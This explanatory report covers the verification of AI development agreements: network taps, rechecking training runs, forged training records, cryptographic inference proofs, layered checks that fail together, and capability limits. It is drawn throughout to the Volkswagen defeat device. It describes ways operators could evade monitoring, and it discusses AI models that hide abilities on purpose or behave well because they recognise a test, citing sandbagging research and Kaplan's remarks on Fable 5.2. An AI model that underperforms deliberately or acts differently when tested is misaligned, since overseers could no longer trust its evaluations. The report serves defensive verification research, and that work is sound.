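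Filling the memory also erases whatever was there. A hidden training run has to keep its partly trained model somewhere, so if the verifier wipes the memory and disks without warning, the operator loses the run's progress or has to bring a copy back past the tap. A one-hour wipe each week would use 0.6 per cent of the chips' time.

#### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose allowing only slow links between groups of 128 chips, which would leave each group to train alone. A group of 128 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

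Suppose the group serves 10,000 tokens a second. With 200 bytes of wrapping per token, it sends out 2 megabytes (16 megabits) a second. If the agreement limits the link to 20 megabits a second, sending one full set of updates for a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 22 hours, whereas an ordinary training run exchanges updates every few seconds.

Methods such as DiLoCo weaken this limit. Rahman's simulated sites needed only 100 megabits a second each, so a verifier that allowed high-bandwidth links for convenience might permit the training it meant to prevent. The limit works better with a tap, because one uncompressed exchange contains more data than the group's replies for a whole day, and the operator would have to declare it as some kind of work.

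### Rechecking a training run

Training is much harder to recompute than inference because each step of a training run depends on every step before it. The contract summary depends only on the model and the customer's request, so the sealed room can repeat it in seconds.

Suppose a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 100,000 steps of 10²⁰ FLOP each. A server with eight H100s would need almost nine hours to repeat one step, and more than three months to repeat 300. It would also need the exact state of the model just before each step it repeats. A common training method stores three numbers per parameter, so the state of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 1.2 terabytes. Saving the state before every step of the run would take 120 petabytes.

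An operator that saved the state only every 1,000 steps would need 120 terabytes of storage. To check a single step, the verifier might have to repeat up to 1,000 steps, which would take the original 10,000 chips seven hours and the server about a year. The verifier could avoid most of this work by choosing which steps to check during the run. The operator would commit to each new state, and the verifier would immediately say whether to keep it.

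#### Forged training records

Researchers have been trying since at least 2021 to find checks that take less computation. That year, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which a developer saves the model at intervals during training and a verifier repeats the stretches in which the weights changed most. Others soon constructed false records that passed. Some exploited the margin of error the verifier had to allow because different chips round numbers differently.

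In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a broader method called proof of training data. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and a series of saved models, and the verifier looks for signs that they do not match. A forger might, for example, train a model on forbidden data and attach it to the end of a permitted run's record.

The main test uses a model's tendency to predict text unusually well for a short time after training on it. If the record lists a passage that the developer never used, this temporary advantage is missing. The test takes little compute because the verifier only has to run the saved models on the passage, without repeating any training. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so that it cannot search for an order that produces the result it wants.

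In experiments with small language models such as GPT-2, the checks detected a wide variety of forgeries, including all the attacks then known against proof of learning. However, the researchers made the forgeries themselves, and a state would have more time and money. The memory test is also poor at detecting small additions of undeclared data, because every declared passage would still show the expected effect.

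Later work has tried to remove the tolerance that forgers exploited. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh reproduced training runs exactly across three Nvidia chips. They calculated at higher precision than the result required, rounded after each stage, and recorded which way to round the close cases. Their largest model had only 117 million parameters, and the main obstacle is still the storage and computing that a model a thousand times larger would need.

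### Checking inference alone

A verifier could avoid the problem if the agreement paused all training. Every chip would have to be idle or producing declared replies from approved models, and the verifier would recompute a sample of the replies. Any chip activity not accounted for by the replies would count as a violation.

The weakness of this approach is that developers now train models partly through inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software grades them, and a training step adjusts the weights. Distillation also starts with ordinary answers from a better model. An inference-only check would pass all of those attempts and answers, since an approved model did produce them.

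The training step could then take place elsewhere. A billion tokens of answers fill only about 4 gigabytes. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on them once takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One eight-chip server could do this in about five hours, and any search for hidden data centres would miss a server on its own.

Inference-only checks could still enforce a ban on the largest training runs if the capture is complete and the accounting for spare capacity is tight. To stop developers from improving models in smaller steps, the verifier also has to know what the model's answers are used for. Cankaya considers the forbidden use of an approved model to be the hardest violation to catch, and suggests that AI agents in the sealed room read the sampled text. The operator would know that these agents were reading, and could write text to mislead them or disguise its training data as ordinary customer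 requests.

### Proofs that need no sealed room

The sealed room is the most delicate part of the design because it holds both the operator's secrets and the verifier's computers. A cryptographic proof could replace it by letting the operator show, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced a given reply. The neutron test similarly compares warheads without recording their design.

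Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. Its proof of a reply is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further contact with the prover. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. A single H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. The operator also needs 39 minutes to prepare a commitment to the weights, which covers about 16 million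 requests.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve needs about nine seconds to produce a proof for 1,000 tokens, compared with 14.3 hours for the previous proof for the same model. Across the team's tests, proving took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

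No company would accept a 72-fold increase in computation to prove every reply, but a verifier needs proofs for only a sample. Proving one request in 10,000 would add about 0.7 per cent to the operator's computation. One H100 would need about 47 minutes to produce the 300 proofs required to detect a 1 per cent rate of false records, and about eight hours to produce the 3,000 required for a 0.1 per cent rate.

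Software errors are another risk. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that a reference version of the checking program accepts only valid claims. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the written paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. A state would want its own experts to compare them.

FlashProve proves where a reply came from but not what else the chips were doing, so it does not help detect undeclared work. It may also lose the evidence in a chip's exact rounding, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers, and Cankaya describes reproducing that rounding inside a proof as an open problem. Proofs for training are less developed, and cryptographers have mostly applied them to light adjustments of finished models.

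Proofs of this kind may reach the market before they are needed for any treaty. Participants in a 2026 meeting on AI verification thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible and commercially useful (*AViD Workshop 2026*). With such a proof, an auditor could confirm that the public is using the model that outside evaluators tested.

### Do six layers fail together?

Network taps are one of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose, and an operator would have to get past all six. If each layer had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98 per cent.

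If there is also a one-in-five chance that the operator has found a single weakness that defeats every layer, the chance of detection falls by a fifth, from 98 to 79 per cent. Adding another six layers with the same weakness would raise it only to 80 per cent. Once a verifier has a few layers, removing a weakness they share raises the chance of detection more than adding another layer does.

Each layer relies on conditions that the operator may be able to undermine.

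| Layer | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A complete list of chips, and a manufacturer that left no hidden flaw |
| Network taps | A declared site, and guards who notice a new cable |
| Power meters and other sensors | A declared site, and guards who notice tampering |
| Whistleblower programmes | Insiders who know about the violation and can report it safely |
| Interviews | A staff list that includes the people who know |
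| National intelligence | Some trace outside the operator's control |

The same condition can defeat more than one layer. An operator that bribed the guards at a declared site could tamper with both the taps and the sensors. An undeclared site would escape both without bribery, and if its chips never appeared on the list, it would escape the chip features too. Interviews would miss staff who worked only at that site. Two of the six layers would remain, and if each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting the site, together they would have a 75 per cent chance.

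The alleged Supermicro scheme used the same replicas for the company's audit and the Commerce Department's inspection, exploiting a weakness that both checks shared. In the 1967 warhead exercise, the operator's staff controlled every laboratory instrument that the inspectors could compare.

Cankaya applies the same caution to the sealed room. The computers that check one another must come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible. Otherwise, one flaw could make them all give the same wrong answer, which would look like a successful check.

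Layers can also weaken one another when the verifier combines their results. If an engineer reports a hidden training run and the taps show nothing unusual, officials may trust the taps over the engineer. An operator that has defeated the taps can use their clean record to discredit the engineer, much as Soviet agents used the exiles' poor reputation in 1962. The verifier should decide in advance which violations each layer could miss, so that a clean result counts as evidence only against violations that layer could have caught.

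Before an agreement takes effect, a verifier can look for shared weaknesses by having a team of testers try one method of cheating at a time against every layer and recording which layers fail together. If taps and sensors both miss the same disguised run, the verifier should count them as one layer for that kind of cheating and spend its money on a check that relies on different people, equipment and records.

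## Capability tests and the Volkswagen defeat device

Recomputation can show that a declared model produced a given reply, but not how capable the model is. An agreement that limits capability therefore needs a capability test, and an operator may arrange for its model to do badly on that test. Volkswagen rigged emissions tests in a similar way for years, and the engineers who exposed it had not set out to find fraud.

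### Three diesel cars on American roads

American regulators approved new cars based on a laboratory test. A driver followed a published schedule of speeds with the car on rollers while instruments measured the exhaust. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams a mile. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the test from readings such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the exhaust controls at full strength only during the test. American law calls such software a defeat device.

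In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. It expected the cars to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. The engineers fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it through cities, on motorways and up mountains. They published their results in May 2014.

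| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, against the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on rural uphill stretches |

Both Volkswagens met the emissions limit on rollers in a Californian laboratory. The software had to recognise only that test, so the engineers could defeat it without knowing it existed, by measuring the same cars on the road. The BMW served as a control, showing that the portable instruments worked and that a diesel car could stay near the limit on the road.

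The road measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's next diesel models without an explanation, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015, 16 months after the road results appeared. About 11 million cars worldwide had the defeat device.

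### A proposed limit on capability

Most of the limits discussed so far cap compute. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limiting ability instead. Developers would agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

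They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that it gave to the n tokens that actually came:

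perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given the tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.8. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 1.04 for the second.

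Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is what to track. He also published the loss of OpenAI's own models, a figure companies normally keep secret.

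Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, has a loss of 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released in November has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach that range two and a half to four months after the November model.

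The gap between Astra and its unreleased successor is only 0.029, or 4 per cent of the score. An operator that made its loss look 4 per cent worse would therefore hide about a generation of progress. A verifier would need to measure loss very precisely, and the companies do not yet measure it in the same way.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. A model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 4 on it, while a model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a perplexity of 2, though neither predicts better than the other. Several people replied that this was easy to correct, including Boaz Barak, who had helped devise the neutron test for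 warheads. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but both companies' models would also have to be tested on the same text, and OpenAI used text from its own code.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 sets out his data in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

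He first objects that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the statistical method behind such a scale, which lets researchers compare models evaluated on different tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
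|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 in Anthropic's scoring. The pattern also appears in Epoch AI's scores, which put o1 and o3 at about 143 and 147 on the original index. Epoch AI also finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason step by step, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

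Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. Neither customers nor staff use a model's loss, so letting it get worse does the developer almost no harm. Making a model look weak on a broad set of practical tests is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to notice a lie. Volkswagen had similar incentives, since full exhaust control had drawbacks on the road and buyers could not see the difference.

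His third objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, honest developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. As evidence he cites automated checks for misbehaviour on four recent Claude models, whose scores improve steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test would get the same scores, and would act like a car with a defeat device even though nobody had installed one.

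### Responses to the proposal

The first objection is the hardest to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but thinks a measure of pretraining misses at least half the picture. He notes that, on OpenAI's own graph, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that developers could now improve existing models enough after pretraining to produce an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers. They still favour the proposed limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the companies could extend it later. They also worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit held and then advance very quickly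 once it was lifted or broken.

Commentators disagree about how much gaming matters. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it must be easy to worsen a model's loss with little harm to its useful abilities. Davidmanheim accepts that a developer bent on sabotage could do this but thinks most other measures would be easier to game. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data. They expect auditors to notice flagrant cases but are less sure about borderline ones. A company might have a good technical reason for a training change that also worsened its loss, and nobody could say confidently whether it was cheating. Daley's account of the test-ban talks suggests that each side would then set the standard of proof that suited it.

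Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add broad tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research AI systems do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track that last measure. As with layers of checks, using several measures helps only if no single trick defeats them all.

### Honest errors in outside estimates

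A low score can be checked against the compute used to train the model, but Kaplan's post shows how unreliable outside estimates of that compute can be. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Public estimates, he writes, have typically been too high. Anthropic had kept its figures secret, as its competitors do, but had not tried to mislead anyone. The estimates were too high because better training methods had reduced the compute needed for a given ability.

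Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, had thought that some of Anthropic's Opus models were trained on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. He now guesses about 25,000 (*backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026). A verifier that relied on the first figure would have wondered why so much compute had produced such a modest model, and might have accused an honest company of hiding something.

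In the thread, backslashN also calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements based on compute, since a hidden project would need less hardware than their designers assumed. Nesov replies that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models and not necessarily the strongest. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips discussed earlier would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the disclosure is worse news for a treaty with a high threshold than for one with a low threshold. California and New York law both use a threshold of 10²⁶. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, even though it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors.

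### What would expose a false low score

A developer can make a model score below its real ability on a test, but this benefits the developer only if the model performs well elsewhere. A model that underperforms everywhere is no more useful than a weak one. Volkswagen's software likewise benefited the company only when its cars were off the test rollers. Verifiers should therefore look for places where the developer benefits from the hidden ability.

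#### Testing the system people use

The nearest equivalent of the road test is to question a model through an ordinary customer's account and compare the results with its official score. If a model got half the questions right in the official test, the verifier could send it 50 equally difficult questions mixed with normal requests. Chance would typically move the result by about 7 percentage points, so a score of 80 per cent would be strong evidence that the official test had understated the model's ability. The verifier would also need proof that the model it tested officially was the one serving customers, which the cryptographic methods described earlier could supply.

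Independent testers already measure public models in this way, though seldom to detect cheating. Their results depend on the model's settings. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration, so some of the difference between the companies may come from the settings. A gap between official and unofficial results is weak evidence of cheating unless both tests use the same settings.

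The larger problem is that the public cannot use the strongest models. Kaplan's post includes three models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's staff were already using the one from November, which scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and test it on the road, but outsiders can test an internal model only if the company gives them access. Customers also never use a model in the state it is in right after pretraining, when developers measure loss.

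#### Fine-tuning by the verifier

Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training. A few examples may be enough to bring out an ability that a model is hiding, whereas teaching it a new one usually takes many more.

Researchers have tested this check more thoroughly than any of the others. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to hide some of their abilities and then tried to recover them. Training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden abilities in full. Recovery was less reliable without good examples, which could be a problem once models can do things that no human can demonstrate.

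In 2025 Jordan Taylor and colleagues, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and the other tried to identify which ones did. The second team could not do so reliably by questioning the models or examining their internal activity. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored every underperforming model to full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove deception.

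A verifier can avoid that difficulty by applying the limit to the score after fine-tuning. It then doesn't need to decide whether the operator cheated, and an honest operator need not fear an unexplained jump. The two sides would have to agree in advance how much extra training to do, because enough of it would push almost any model over the limit. Larsen and colleagues suggest a similar training pass for loss, but warn that it might not undo every distortion. The verifier also needs access to the weights, which no rival government would hand over, so the fine-tuning would have to happen somewhere like the sealed room proposed for recomputation.

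#### Comparison with compute and real use

A model that took ten times as much compute as its predecessor but scored no better would deserve a closer look. A smaller discrepancy would mean little. GPT-4.5 was larger than OpenAI's earlier models but scored well below o3 because the two differed in their later training. A verifier who judged scores by compute alone would have flagged it. Compute records would be more useful if the operator had to declare them and inspectors could recompute samples, which would remove the kind of error that Kaplan describes.

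How a model is used is probably better evidence of its capability than a test score. If engineers inside a company give their hardest work to a model that officially performs poorly, the official score is suspect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems and how they divide their compute. Anthropic has published a first set of its own figures, but it collected them itself, so for now they are declarations that a verifier would need to check.

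#### Tests without warning

Volkswagen knew the schedule of the official test. When California's regulators repeated one phase of it many times, the cars' emissions rose as the test went on. An AI verifier could also make its tests less predictable by keeping the questions secret and choosing when to ask them, but a secret test still fails if the model can tell it from ordinary work. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested, so invented questions may work less well each year. Questions taken from real use would be harder to recognise, but they contain customers' private information, so the verifier would have to use them inside the operator's building.

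METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A verifier that doesn't know how well the best models should do will struggle to recognise a score that is too low.

Weapons inspectors have long used surprise visits, but AI models have rarely been tested without notice. The closest proposal to surprise testing is Anthropic's plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. Evaluators who are there every day would not have to announce visits, and they could test internal models that the public never sees.

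Evaluators would also need time to act. Kaplan supports Dario Amodei's idea that a company wait some days after training a new internal model before using it for AI research. If evaluators could test the model during that wait, they might find a hidden ability before the company used it. The West Virginia engineers, by comparison, published their results when most of the cars were already on the road.
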